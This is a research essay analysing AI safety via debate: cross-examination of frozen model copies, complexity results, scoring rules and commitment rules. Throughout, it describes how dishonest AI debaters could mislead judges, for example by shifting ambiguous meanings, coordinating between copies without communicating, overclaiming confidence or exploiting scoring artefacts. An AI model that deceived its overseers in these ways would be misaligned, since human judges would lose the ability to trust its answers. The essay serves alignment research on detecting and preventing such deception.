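A dishonest pair could also agree beforehand to answer "yes" to everything, so that their answers never differ and no challenge succeeds. A possible fix is to reverse the question for one partner at random. One might be asked whether B thinks an animal is a dog, and the other whether B thinks it is not a dog, so two yeses would conflict. The fix fails if the partners can tell which question has been reversed, and it restricts A to questions that are easy to reverse. A reply suggested exploiting the pair's strategy by wording the question so that a "yes" supports A's argument.

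Yes-or-no questions can also fail to reveal that a debater is changing its answer to fit what it has already said. In a game where A has to guess B's secret word, B could switch words whenever A gets close, always to one that fits the answers so far. Asking B and B\* for the word itself would expose this, but comparing their yes-or-no answers might not. Longer answers are harder to compare, though, because they can differ in ways that usually don't matter, as "dog" and "canine" do. One commenter thought this was why A\* compares the answers.

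The betting problem arises only with the human stand-in. When a model questions frozen copies, a difference between two answers doesn't automatically decide the debate, and the judge can dismiss an irrelevant contradiction. But the problem with abstruse questions remains. An opponent who can ask ten copies and quote selectively has a good chance of making an honest debater look inconsistent on some obscure point, and the judge may not know enough to see that it is irrelevant.

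### Copies that predict one another

Keeping copies apart stops them from exchanging messages, but identical models may be able to coordinate without communicating. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) discusses two ways agents could do this. They might all choose the most salient option, known as a focal point, or each might base its choice on the fact that the others reason in exactly the same way.

If the copies all settle on the most obvious meaning of "displacement", they give a consistent answer that the honest debater can use. But a copy may work out from the question how the debate has gone. If opponents ask about the air only after attacking the claim that displacement increases, a copy can infer which attack they are making and reply "only ice". This breaks the second step of the argument, which requires the copy not to know what opponents will attack. A commenter raised the same point about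 the team version, where B\* could win by predicting how A and B would behave and matching B's answer.

The order of questions gives some protection. In the prime-number example, the honest debater asks before choosing an objection, so there is no attack yet for the copy to infer. If the copy predicts one anyway, the honest debater can hear the answer and attack the other sub-claim. The commenter preferred to drop frozen copies and have B answer directly, with A asking as soon as B seems to be using an ambiguity to evade. A might then have to switch from one line of attack to the other, which would take longer.

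Debaters also need to predict each other. In the iceberg example, the honest debater can just ask. But some arguments leave open more details than anyone could ask about, and for these Barnes and colleagues rely on the honest debater knowing what the opponent's copies would say. They justify this by saying that the debaters are copies of one model, so each knows everything the other knows.

A commenter doubted that this follows, because two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each work on their own puzzle and know little about the other's, even if both could see both puzzles. A respondent suggested having the debaters share activations (the intermediate results of the network's calculations) as well as parameters. One model could have two output stages, or a single output stage that runs once for each side. The respondent was fairly uncertain about such details, but less so than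 about whether anything of this kind would work.

### A game that may never settle

Barnes and colleagues also suspected that their own rule creates a game with no equilibrium, meaning that at least one debater always has a reason to change strategy. A debater benefits if its copies agree with each other and its opponent can't predict what they will say, but the opponent is another copy of the same model.

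Their example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate in secret. Making the same move corresponds to giving consistent answers in cross-examination.

Whether this game has an equilibrium depends on who counts as a player. Suppose all four people choose independently, each playing rock, paper or scissors a third of the time, and the game is a draw if both teams fail to match. No one can do better by changing only their own strategy, because every move has the same chance of matching the partner's and of beating the other team. This is an equilibrium by the usual definition, although teammates match only a third of the time.

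The equilibrium fails if teammates can change their strategies together. If both members of one team switch to rock, they always match. The other team, still choosing at random, fails to match in six cases out of nine and plays a pair of scissors in one, so the team that switched wins seven times in nine. But a team that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors. A team can become less predictable by having its members randomize independently, but then they sometimes fail to match. So when each team acts as one player and has no shared secret, there is no equilibrium, and Barnes and colleagues are right. This case is more relevant to AI debate, because training one model changes all of its copies at once.

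A shared secret would restore the equilibrium. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) analyses a similar four-player game in which teammates can correlate their moves. The only solution is for each team to choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A debater could do something similar by choosing a meaning at random before making a statement, if its frozen copies kept a private record of the choice. But then the honest debater could no longer foresee the answers. It could still ask about one phrase, but not about every detail of a very large argument, so secrecy might remove knowledge that it needs in the hardest cases.

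Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. In the same four-player game, ordinary self-play, where each side keeps learning to beat the other's current strategy, cycled endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. A method designed for teams with different members converged quickly. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) reports a similar failure in a team version of matching pennies, a two-choice game in which one side wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The game penalizes teammates who fail to coordinate. It has only one equilibrium, and standard gradient methods, which improve strategies in small steps, all failed to reach it. A variant inspired by control theory succeeded.

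These are tiny games without language or a judge, so they show only that the worry is reasonable. Cycling might be less harmful in a debate, because a dishonest debater whose copies alternate from month to month between "only ice" and "ice and air" still loses each time to an opponent who asks first. Cycling would matter more where the honest debater depends on predicting what its opponent means, because it could learn to expect one meaning just as the opponent abandoned it.

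Training also has to reach honest play from its starting point, which is probably two debaters that both mislead the judge some of the time. Barnes and colleagues worried that telling judges to assume one perfectly honest side would give a debater no reward for becoming slightly less dishonest. A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that if cross-examination often catches lies, the debater who lies more will usually be caught first, so lying less should be rewarded. This depends on how judges treat a lie about something irrelevant, since a debater caught on one point will argue that the point doesn't matter.

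## What cross-examination adds in theory

In a plain debate, everything the judge learns about a debater's meaning has to fit in the transcript, which limits the problems debate can settle. Barnes and colleagues argue that frozen copies raise this limit from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and also covers computations whose memory is far too large to describe to a judge. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats such results as lower bounds, so cross-examination might also settle problems beyond NEXP.

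### Why plain debate stops at PSPACE

A computer can work out who would win a plain debate by trying every statement and every reply in turn, backtracking at the end of each line. This may take exponential time, but the computer only has to store the line it is exploring, which is never longer than the transcript. So a computer with polynomial memory can solve any problem that plain debate can.

In the debate itself, the limit appears as ambiguity. Suppose the debaters disagree about how a computation ends after $2^n$ steps. The dishonest debater describes the computer's state (everything in its memory) at the halfway point, and the honest debater picks the half that contains an error, as it did with the list of numbers. This works as long as each state fits in the transcript.

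Suppose that a state has 1,000 bits and the transcript has room for 200. A description of the midpoint leaves 800 bits unspecified, so $2^{800}$ different states fit it. The honest debater can still handle the first round, because the start and the claimed end of the computation are both definite. Barnes and colleagues reason that one precise midpoint follows from the start and a different one leads to the claimed end. The honest debater can ask about a bit where the two midpoints differ, then attack whichever half the answer makes false.

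A round later, the dishonest debater is defending a stretch whose beginning, middle and end are all vague. Vast numbers of midpoints fit some reading of the beginning, and vast numbers fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. Each answer the dishonest debater gives live settles only one bit, and the debater can choose it to suit the current attack. No polynomial number of questions is sure to reveal which half is wrong.

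### How frozen copies reach NEXP

A copy saved at the start of the debate has to answer without knowing where the debate went. Barnes and colleagues build their argument on this:

1. Take every question of the form "what is bit $i$ of the state at step $k$?" A copy saved at the start has a most likely answer to each one, written $S_k[i]$. Together these answers give a complete state $S_k$ for every step, although nobody ever writes it out.
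2. The dishonest debater's final state is wrong, so this sequence of states must contain an error. The honest debater knows what the copies would answer, so it can tell which half of the sequence contains an error and challenge that half. After $n$ rounds, the dispute is about a single step.
3. One step of a computation depends on only a few bits. The dishonest debater has to say what they are, and the judge can check the step.
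4. If the dishonest debater gives the bits from the sequence, the step breaks the rules. If it changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks copies from the start about that bit and shows the judge an answer that conflicts.

Suppose a computation has 1,024 steps, and ten halvings narrow it to the step from 700 to 701. The rule is that a bit becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. According to the copies, both neighbours were 1 at step 700 and the bit became 1 at step 701, which breaks the rule. The live debater can make the step follow the rule by claiming that the left neighbour was 0. But each copy from the start is more likely than not to answer 1, so the chance that ten copies all answer 0 is less than one in a thousand.

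For NEXP, a debater may also have to defend a solution that is exponentially long, such as a timetable with $2^n$ entries. The entries are more bits that copies can be asked about. If a valid timetable exists, the honest debater can choose one in advance, such as the first in alphabetical order, so that all its copies describe the same one. If none exists, any timetable the dishonest debater's copies describe must contain a clash, and the honest debater can point to it.

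A frozen copy in effect serves as an exponentially long document that nobody has to write. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater writes the document out. For a circuit with $2^n$ gates, the judge would read only $n+3$ bits, but the debater would have to write $2^n$ values. Frozen copies produce only the values a debater asks for.

The judge needs to read enough to say which step is in dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads only about $\log n$ bits can reach only polynomially many places in the record, however long it is. Debates with such a judge can settle only problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each question size.

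### The comparison with several isolated provers

Complexity theorists had already found that isolating provers from one another adds this kind of power. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge with access to random numbers can settle by questioning several untrusted provers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. With only one prover, the class is IP, which equals PSPACE.

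A single prover can fit each answer to the questions it has already heard. Isolated provers can't, so in practice they have to answer from a plan made in advance, as frozen copies do.

The big difference is that the judge in the classical setting has no honest debater to help, and has to find one error among exponentially many steps by asking random questions. The classical proofs make this possible by translating the computation into polynomials, which spreads a single error so widely that a random question is likely to hit it. In a debate, the honest debater finds the error and the judge checks only that step.

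Translating a computation into polynomials requires its exact rules. Nobody has exact rules for how a human judges whether a contract clause is fair, but a judge can ask a person for that judgement. Theorists call a black box that can be consulted in this way an oracle, and say that a result relativizes if it still holds when everyone can consult one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the equality between debate and PSPACE relativizes, while IP = PSPACE does not. Debate still works with an oracle because the judge needs to consult it only for the step in dispute.

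The classical methods may still be useful. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes every existing debate protocol as insufficient in some way. One of its open problems is whether cross-examination can be added to prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments, and whether methods from multi-prover proofs would help.

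### What the argument takes for granted

**Isolated copies** are the easiest condition to meet. A copy might still guess from a question which attack is under way, but this is harmless in the formal argument because $S_k[i]$ is defined as the answer to that exact question, so it already includes anything a copy would infer from being asked. This depends on fixed wording, because if debaters can phrase questions freely, one bit may have several different answers, and the honest debater has to foresee all of them.

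The honest debater chooses a half by predicting what the opponent's copies would say about exponentially many bits. Debaters assigned to different sides may not know the same things, so the objection about two copies racing to solve separate puzzles applies here.

Christiano's reply, that the debaters could share activations, resembles a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to let each debater see the other's activations from earlier turns. They thought this would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But activations record the thinking a debater has already done, so they may not contain its answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

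With unlimited computing power, the objection mostly disappears. The honest debater can run its own copy of the opponent on every possible question and record how often it gives each answer. The puzzle-solvers know little about each other's work only because they are short of time. So the assumption that debaters can predict each other depends heavily on their having unlimited computing power.

No physical system could follow $2^{100}$ steps, so real debaters lack the unlimited computation that the theory assumes and can run into obfuscated arguments. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that unlimited computation is even the right model of an AI system's advantage. They expect that no AI system will solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone those of PSPACE, and think AI systems will outdo people mainly by learning facts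 about the world that people haven't learned. If so, we can learn little from NEXP about which questions a real debate could settle, though the argument still explains why fixed answers help against ambiguity.

A judge can check one step of a computation against exact rules, but an argument about a topic like icebergs has no such rules. Irving and colleagues give an example in which a judge might still be able to check a step. If both debaters accept that a certain mathematical object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that each of these is unique, the judge can conclude that the object is unique without knowing what the terms mean. They were unsure whether people do this reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

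*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a judge who makes mistakes. A person questions one model, with no opposing debater, and accepts a claim after enough passed checks or rejects it after a failed one. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a true claim passes each check 98% of the time, it survives ten checks about 82% of the time and thirty about 55%. A debate that narrows to one step avoids this accumulation of errors, but a mistake on that step decides the debate.

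Zhang and colleagues also deal with a model that steers the conversation towards safe topics. Their bound on accepting a false claim still holds when follow-up questions depend on earlier answers, as long as each round includes a random check whose probability is set before the round. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for clashes. If the schedule breaks one of its 200 requirements, a random check finds the problem with probability 1/200, and even 200 independent checks find it only 63% of the time. An honest opposing debater who knew about the clash could point to it at once.

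Training may not find optimal play, even in a plain debate. Barnes and colleagues suspected that cross-examination creates a game with no equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in plain debate in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against copies of the opponent saved at different points in training sometimes prevents this.

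Lechner and colleagues study the learning problem directly. Their debaters face a series of questions and see the judge's verdict on each debate, but never the correct answer. They also don't know exactly how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues construct some problems in which debaters who compete can never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

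Their result about bad verdicts is more worrying. For any constant $d$ above 1, they construct problems where the best deterministic learner makes $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs $k$ times, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to $dk$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, $k$ wrong labels add about $k$ mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. So for large $d$, a judge who errs in 1% of debates could leave the debaters wrong much more often than that.

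These results are worst cases, and the theoretical model doesn't include cross-examination. A language model also starts with a lot of knowledge about how people judge things. But the results do show that training may not find an honest winning strategy even when one provably exists.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computation. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater's work should be comparable to solving the problem directly, and the judge's work should be much less. An honest win in this model means that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because the dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

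In the first case, a person always gives the same answer to the same question. Without cross-examination, the debaters halve a computation of $T$ steps about $\log_2 T$ times, and each time the judge reads a full memory state of size $S$. For a million steps and a memory of 10,000 symbols, the judge reads about 200,000 symbols in total. With cross-examination, one debater writes out every step, and the judge needs only about 20 bits to locate the disputed step and at most one human judgement to check it.

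The record here is short enough for a debater to write, so nobody has to question a frozen copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination to include the judge's freedom to read selectively. As in the NEXP argument, the judge benefits by never having to read a whole state.

In exchange, the result applies to a much smaller class of problems. The computation can have only polynomially many steps, and a person with enough time must be able to check it by reading the whole record. A debater may propose its own solution and argue for it, but the theorem counts only the work of defending the solution, not of finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do about efficient computations that have no record a person could check.

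### Sampling noisy human judgements

Human judgements vary, and this gives a dishonest debater a new way to cheat. Suppose a plan depends on 20 yes-or-no judgements, and people split evenly on each one. If a debater reports "yes" every time, each report is plausible, but the chance of 20 yeses in a row is about one in a million. Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 that checking steps one at a time can't catch this, and left the problem open.

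The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues solves it by taking the choice of outcome away from the debaters. Debater A claims that a computation outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and debater B disputes this. At each step, A states the probability $\hat p$ that the next bit is 1. Then each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part:

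$$z = (z_A + z_B) \bmod 1.$$

The next bit is 1 if $z \le \hat p$ and 0 otherwise. For example, if A has stated $\hat p = 0.75$ and the copies answer 0.62 and 0.85, the sum is 1.47, so $z$ is 0.47 and the bit is 1.

One honest copy is enough to make $z$ fair. If $z_A$ is uniformly random, adding any fixed number and dropping the whole part rotates it around a circle, so the result is still uniformly random. The dishonest side would have to know the honest number first to steer $z$. A debater who had seen 0.62 and wanted 0.10 could answer 0.48, but a copy that can't see the other number can't do this.

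Language models are often poor at producing random numbers, which could weaken this step. The two frozen copies show that the debaters can generate fair randomness between them, but a trusted random number generator would also work. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they replaced the copies with an outside source of randomness.

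B can still object to the stated probability. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, A reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. A excludes one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If B objects, the debate stops and the judge asks human raters about that study. A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, and B wins otherwise.

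This check rewards A for predicting what raters will say. If most raters share a misconception, A wins by predicting it. The theorem's standard of correctness is human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in that judgement as a problem for future work.

The judge also has to allow some error in A's figures, because nobody can estimate a probability exactly. In the work of Holland, Zhu and Xue, this tolerance lets a debater bias its reports. Small errors could also add up over many steps and change the final answer, so the theorem requires the computation to be stable, or $K$-Lipschitz. This means that changing the probabilities of all the human answers by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final output by less than $K\delta$.

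The number of human judgements the judge needs grows with $K^2$. Since checking the whole computation takes at most about $T$ judgements, debate saves effort only when $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. In the best case, $K$ stays constant as the task gets longer, but the number of judgements can still be large. For $K=1$, the protocol as written lets A's figure differ from the raters' by less than 1/600, and the judge collects roughly 20 million ratings to settle one dispute. The Lean version uses different constants, and the theorem is about how the number of judgements grows.

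A task easily meets the condition if its final answer follows the average of a thousand judgements, because shifting each probability by 0.001 shifts the result by only 0.001. A task that requires every judgement to be favourable can fail badly. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if raters approve all 1,000 of its clauses, and each clause has a 99.99% chance of approval. The contract passes about 90% of the time. If the chance for each clause drops by 0.001, to 99.89%, the contract passes only about 33% of the time, so $K$ is above 500. $K^2$ is then over 250,000, far more than the 1,000 judgements needed to check every clause.

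This is awkward because Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce their method with the example of legal contracts in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Their result for judgements that never vary covers such contracts, but their result for noisy judgements offers no savings on them.

Stable tasks may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful, and show that a single prover is enough when the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the judge consults the oracle about $1/\varepsilon$ times, and the guarantee holds against provers with limited computing power. The Lipschitz condition allows every answer to shift slightly, while this one allows a few answers to be completely wrong. The contract fails the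 stability condition too, because a single rejected clause changes the outcome.

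## Binding debaters to what they have said

Frozen copies help the judge because their answers settle what a debater's argument is before anyone attacks it. This makes cross-examination a form of commitment, but there are simpler ways to hold a debater to what it has said. Some fix the text of an argument, some the meaning of its terms, and some the points both sides accept. Others only penalize a debater for changing its position.

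### Writing the whole argument down

The simplest way to bind debaters is to make each one write out its full argument before the debate starts. A commenter on the December 2020 article by Barnes and Christiano proposed a version in which both debaters write detailed arguments in language the judge can understand, then read each other's. During the debate, they may quote short passages from the opponent's text. If the honest debater quotes a passage and says it is unsupported, the opponent has to produce the sentences that support it. An argument for a wrong answer should contain either a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the judge only has to read the lines in dispute.

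A full written argument binds a debater to its sentences and to how they fit together. It doesn't fix the meaning of the words, which is why precommitment failed in the team's own trials. But a detailed text leaves less room for reinterpretation than a list of short claims. In the iceberg debate, a full argument would have to give the displaced volumes before and after the air escapes. The honest debater could then quote a line that counts the air alongside one that leaves it out.

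A reply in the same thread agreed that the proposal works, but only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write down. The limit is how much the debaters can write, which may be far more than the judge can read. For a list of a million numbers, a debater would have to write about a million partial sums, which a computer can easily do. But no debater could write out a computation of $2^{100}$ steps, and debate was supposed to help with such computations by following a single path through them.

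In complexity theory terms, writing everything out shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA. In MA, a prover gives a single proof of polynomial length, and a judge who may use random numbers checks it in polynomial time.

The loss may be smaller than it looks. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA anyway. The reply's author also thought the proposal was close to how they would run debate in practice. Barnes and Christiano point out that arguments short enough to check in full don't need a complicated debate. Both sides can write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go over every step.

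Cross-examination gives much of the same effect without the text, so Barnes and colleagues describe precommitment as something it provides "for free".

### Binding words, meanings and concessions

The early-2020 rules also helped hold debaters to their exact wording by letting them number a piece of text and later refer to it by that number, for example by writing that (3) implies (4). Barnes and colleagues told judges that they could trust these references to reproduce the text correctly. Numbering saved space and prevented misquotation, but it did not remove ambiguity, since an exact quotation of "the iceberg's displacement increases" is as ambiguous as the original.

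Questioning a frozen copy of a debater fixes what a word means only in the statement the copy dates from. If a debater uses "displacement" in round 2 and again in round 4, a different copy defines each use. The debater may change the meaning between rounds, and the opponent has to show that the argument needed it to stay the same.

Agreement creates a different kind of commitment, because judges may treat conceded objections, and anything else both sides accept, as true. Barnes and colleagues hoped cross-examination would help build a pool of such claims, because it lets a debater force the opponent to take a position on any point. Neither side can later dispute a claim in the pool, though they can still disagree about what it implies.

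A debater may concede an objection for tactical reasons, since an objection it challenges can end up deciding the debate. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if it concedes a false but harmless objection, and an 85% chance of winning a round about that objection. It does better to concede, and the judge then adds a false claim to the pool on that basis. If the claim matters later, the honest debater can no longer dispute it.

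When a debate ended early because no challenged objection remained, judges also had to assume that the other claims had no obvious objection. Barnes and colleagues already doubted their instructions about conceded objections, and they saw that the problem is circular, because how a judge should update depends on how debaters decide what to concede, which they do by predicting how the judge will update.

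### Making the score depend on earlier answers

By December 2020 the team was relying more on scoring. A debater can say anything under this approach, but its earlier choices and answers affect how high it can score.

One rule deals with looping, in which a dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question to stop the debate from reaching a claim simple enough for the judge to check. Suppose a coin toss at each step decides which debater chooses where the debate continues. If the honest debater needs ten steps to reach a claim the judge can check, and the opponent returns to the original question at every opportunity, the honest debater has to win ten tosses in a row, which takes 2,046 tosses on average.

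Barnes and Christiano address this with recursion payments. At the end of each round, each debater says whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If one would, that debater chooses where to go next. If both would, one of them is picked at random to choose.

The proposal doesn't specify the size of the payment, which has to fall within limits. If a win is worth 1 point and each payment is 0.01, the ten useful steps cost the honest debater at most 0.10, while an opponent who loops a hundred times spends 1 point, the full value of a win. At 0.20 per step, the honest debater would have to spend up to 2 points to win 1, so it would give up. Deeper arguments therefore need smaller payments, which allow more looping.

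Within those limits, the rule has the kind of justification Barnes wanted. She told Filan she hoped for principled arguments that a rule excludes "whole classes of strategies", not just the observation that people had tried to break it and failed. The argument for this rule covers every way of wasting rounds by repeating a question, however the debater words it, as long as each repetition leaves the debater worse off.

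#### Claims that depend on each other

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which part is wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater has good independent reasons for its answer, so it knows that A and B can't both be true. If it has to judge each claim separately, it can only give each a 50% chance of being true. A judge who treats the two claims as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true.

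Barnes and Christiano solve this with conditioning. When a debater writes a series of questions and answers them, both debaters must answer each later question assuming the writer's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater now gives A a 50% chance of being true, and B no chance if A is true. These answers imply a zero chance that both are true, which matches what the debater believes.

The rule binds the dishonest debater to A while it argues for B, so it can't defend B with a story in which A is false. The rule also reduces the number of probabilities needed. With 20 sub-claims there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of true and false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has one version of its guarantee that requires exponentially more computation as sub-claims are added, because a debater has to represent its probabilities for every combination. Conditioning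 needs only 20 probabilities, since it follows the one combination that the opponent has asserted. However, an answer about B given A is hard to check by itself, because if A is false, B may well be true.

#### Why the more confident debater shouldn't win

Once debaters can state probabilities, picking the better answer in each debate no longer rewards honesty. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater was closer, so it wins 98% of the time. A model rewarded for winning will learn to exaggerate.

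The remedy is a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring probabilities so that debaters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic rule gives a debater who says $q$ a score of $\ln q$ if the claim is true and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is false. If the true probability is $p$, the average score is

$$p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q=p$. The scores are all negative, and closer to zero is better.

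| | Honest debater says 98% | Dishonest debater says 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the claim is true (98% of cases) | -0.020 | -0.0001 |
| Score if the claim is false (2% of cases) | -3.912 | -9.210 |
| Average score | -0.098 | -0.184 |

In every 100 cases, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 in each of the 98 where the claim is true and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, for an average loss of 0.086 per case. This average loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two stated probabilities, which Barnes and Christiano describe informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. The rule works only if training maximizes the average score rather than the chance of winning.

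The honest debater's advantage comes entirely from the rare claims that are false. In a batch of 50 such debates, there is a 36% chance that every claim is true, in which case the overclaimer does better over the whole batch. Training therefore needs many debates to discourage exaggeration reliably.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how clearly the scores separate an honest debater from an overclaimer. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. In this example the honest debater averages 0.0196 and the overclaimer 0.0200, a difference that could easily be too small to affect training. The logarithmic rule separates them much more clearly, but it gives an infinite penalty to a debater who says 100% and is wrong, so anyone using it has to limit the penalty.

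Recursion payments complicate this further. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew as trees, the debaters' answers at the end points were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. If such a claim is certain, the logarithmic rule gives the 100% answer an advantage of only 0.04 over the 96% answer. If the recursion payment is larger than that, a debater has no reason to recurse to the claim, even if it knows it is right.

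A score also needs an outcome to compare with the debaters' probabilities. If that outcome is the judge's verdict, the score rewards debaters for predicting the judge's mistakes. Human raters cause the same problem in doubly-efficient debate.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives some evidence on how hard the learning part is, though it did not test the 2020 rules. Guan and Hou trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in prover-estimator debate, where one debater (the prover) splits a claim into sub-claims and the other (the estimator) states a probability for each. They trained the estimator on its Brier score. The questions came from a reading-comprehension test with long passages, and stronger language models judged the simple claims.

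The estimator didn't reliably improve. In the run with the smallest model, its accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%, and the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. That may be right, but their experiment can't separate it from simpler explanations. The models were small, the verdicts were noisy, and the prover was updated only every fifth iteration for up to 100 iterations, or about twenty times at most. The result shows that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee well-calibrated debaters, but it is weak evidence about whether a stronger model would learn from the rule.

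### The rule that a proven lie loses

Judges penalize a broken commitment most harshly when they assume, as the early-2020 rules required, that one debater is perfectly honest. If a frozen copy of a debater contradicts the live one and the judge takes this as proof of a lie, that debater loses even if the lie is irrelevant, because a perfectly honest debater wouldn't have told it.

The rule can be useful even if the assumption is false. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is the best strategy if judges who make the assumption prefer an honest debater to every kind of dishonest one more than half the time. How judges decide when both debaters lie doesn't change that conclusion, though it does affect training.

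The researcher Abram Demski examined rules of this kind in an online discussion with Christiano in 2020. He wanted a judge's instructions to make truthful debate stable, to give useful feedback before debaters have learned to be truthful, and to be possible for a person to follow. He didn't think any simple rule did all three.

He began with judges who vote for the answer they believe. Such a judge has no reason to vote for a debater just because it caught the other in a lie. When both debaters argue badly, a lie is poor evidence about which answer is right, and it may have nothing to do with the question. Early in training, the judge has no reason to trust what either debater claims about parts of a problem, so a debater gains nothing by breaking the problem down. Later, if the judge has come to trust whoever answers first, it sees the other debater's criticism as more lying.

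So Demski considered a stricter rule, under which whoever first says something the judge can recognize as false loses. This makes it safest to say as little as possible. In his example, the judge can't add up a long list of numbers. The first debater says the total is 92 and gives no breakdown. The second says it is 91, with the two halves of the list adding up to 50 and 41. The first debater calls this a lie but refuses to say which half is wrong. It has made only one claim, which the judge can't check, while the second has made three. If the judge also believes that whoever answers first usually takes the true answer, the first debater wins.

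Christiano replied that judges should reward explanation directly. A debater who justifies its answer should beat one who neither justifies its own answer nor challenges its opponent's justification. How much the judge can infer from a missing challenge depends on how many rounds remain. With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess, but if no one challenges a statement with $N+1$ rounds left, the judge assumes that it would have survived a debate of $N$ rounds.

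In the adding example, suppose a debater claims that four numbers add up to 33, and the opponent doesn't challenge the total. If plenty of rounds remain, this silence is good evidence that the total is correct, because the opponent could have narrowed the dispute over a false total to a pair of numbers that the judge can add. In the last round, the same silence is almost no evidence, because the opponent has no rounds left in which to do this.

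Demski objected that if debaters know when the debate will end, they can say something indefensible in the last round. In the round before that, they can say something that would take two rounds to refute, and so on. He suggested ending debates at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round. Christiano thought debate wouldn't work that way. He preferred to have judges distrust late claims. In the last round, a judge shouldn't accept "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the step to X are all obvious, and a debater who says it suspects X should beat one who says X is definitely true.

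This deals with silence fairly well, at least once debaters have learned to challenge false claims, but it helps less early in training. Christiano accepted that judges can't make these inferences then, when a dishonest justification may go unpunished, and expected opponents to learn to challenge it. Even at the end of training, he thought, a missing challenge shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from one. He said the open research question is what a judge can conclude from this. Recursion payments make the inference a little more definite, because a debater who stays silent has decided that a challenge is worth less than the payment it requires.

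In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy suggested a way to stop judges from trusting the first answer. Researchers could ask yes-or-no questions and assign one side to each debater, so that the judge has no idea in advance which one is right. Demski said this would greatly reduce his concern about judges who vote for what they believe.

Scoring rules can also reward silence unless their designers plan for it. When Guan and Hou ran debates without any training, some episodes showed a perfect Brier score of zero because the estimator had failed to state a valid probability, so there was no error to count. They recognized these scores as an artefact, but a model trained on them could learn to stop answering.

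### When binding hurts the honest debater

The rule that a debater loses if proven to have lied is safe only if honest debaters never say anything false. In practice, honest debaters make mistakes, and a judge who knows little about the subject may not be able to tell a mistake from a lie.

The OpenAI team ran into a milder version of this problem. Barnes and Christiano published part of an honest argument about the three icebergs and noted that the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular point. The writer hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support the argument, and would have needed to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg (gravity and the buoyancy of both the water and the air). Under a rule that held debaters to their first draft, the honest side would have lost despite having the correct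 answer.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that forbidding debaters to change their arguments is unnatural, because people learn from each other as they argue. They defended the rule for debaters at the end of training, who already know the best arguments on both sides. Before then, the rule penalizes a debater for switching to a better argument.

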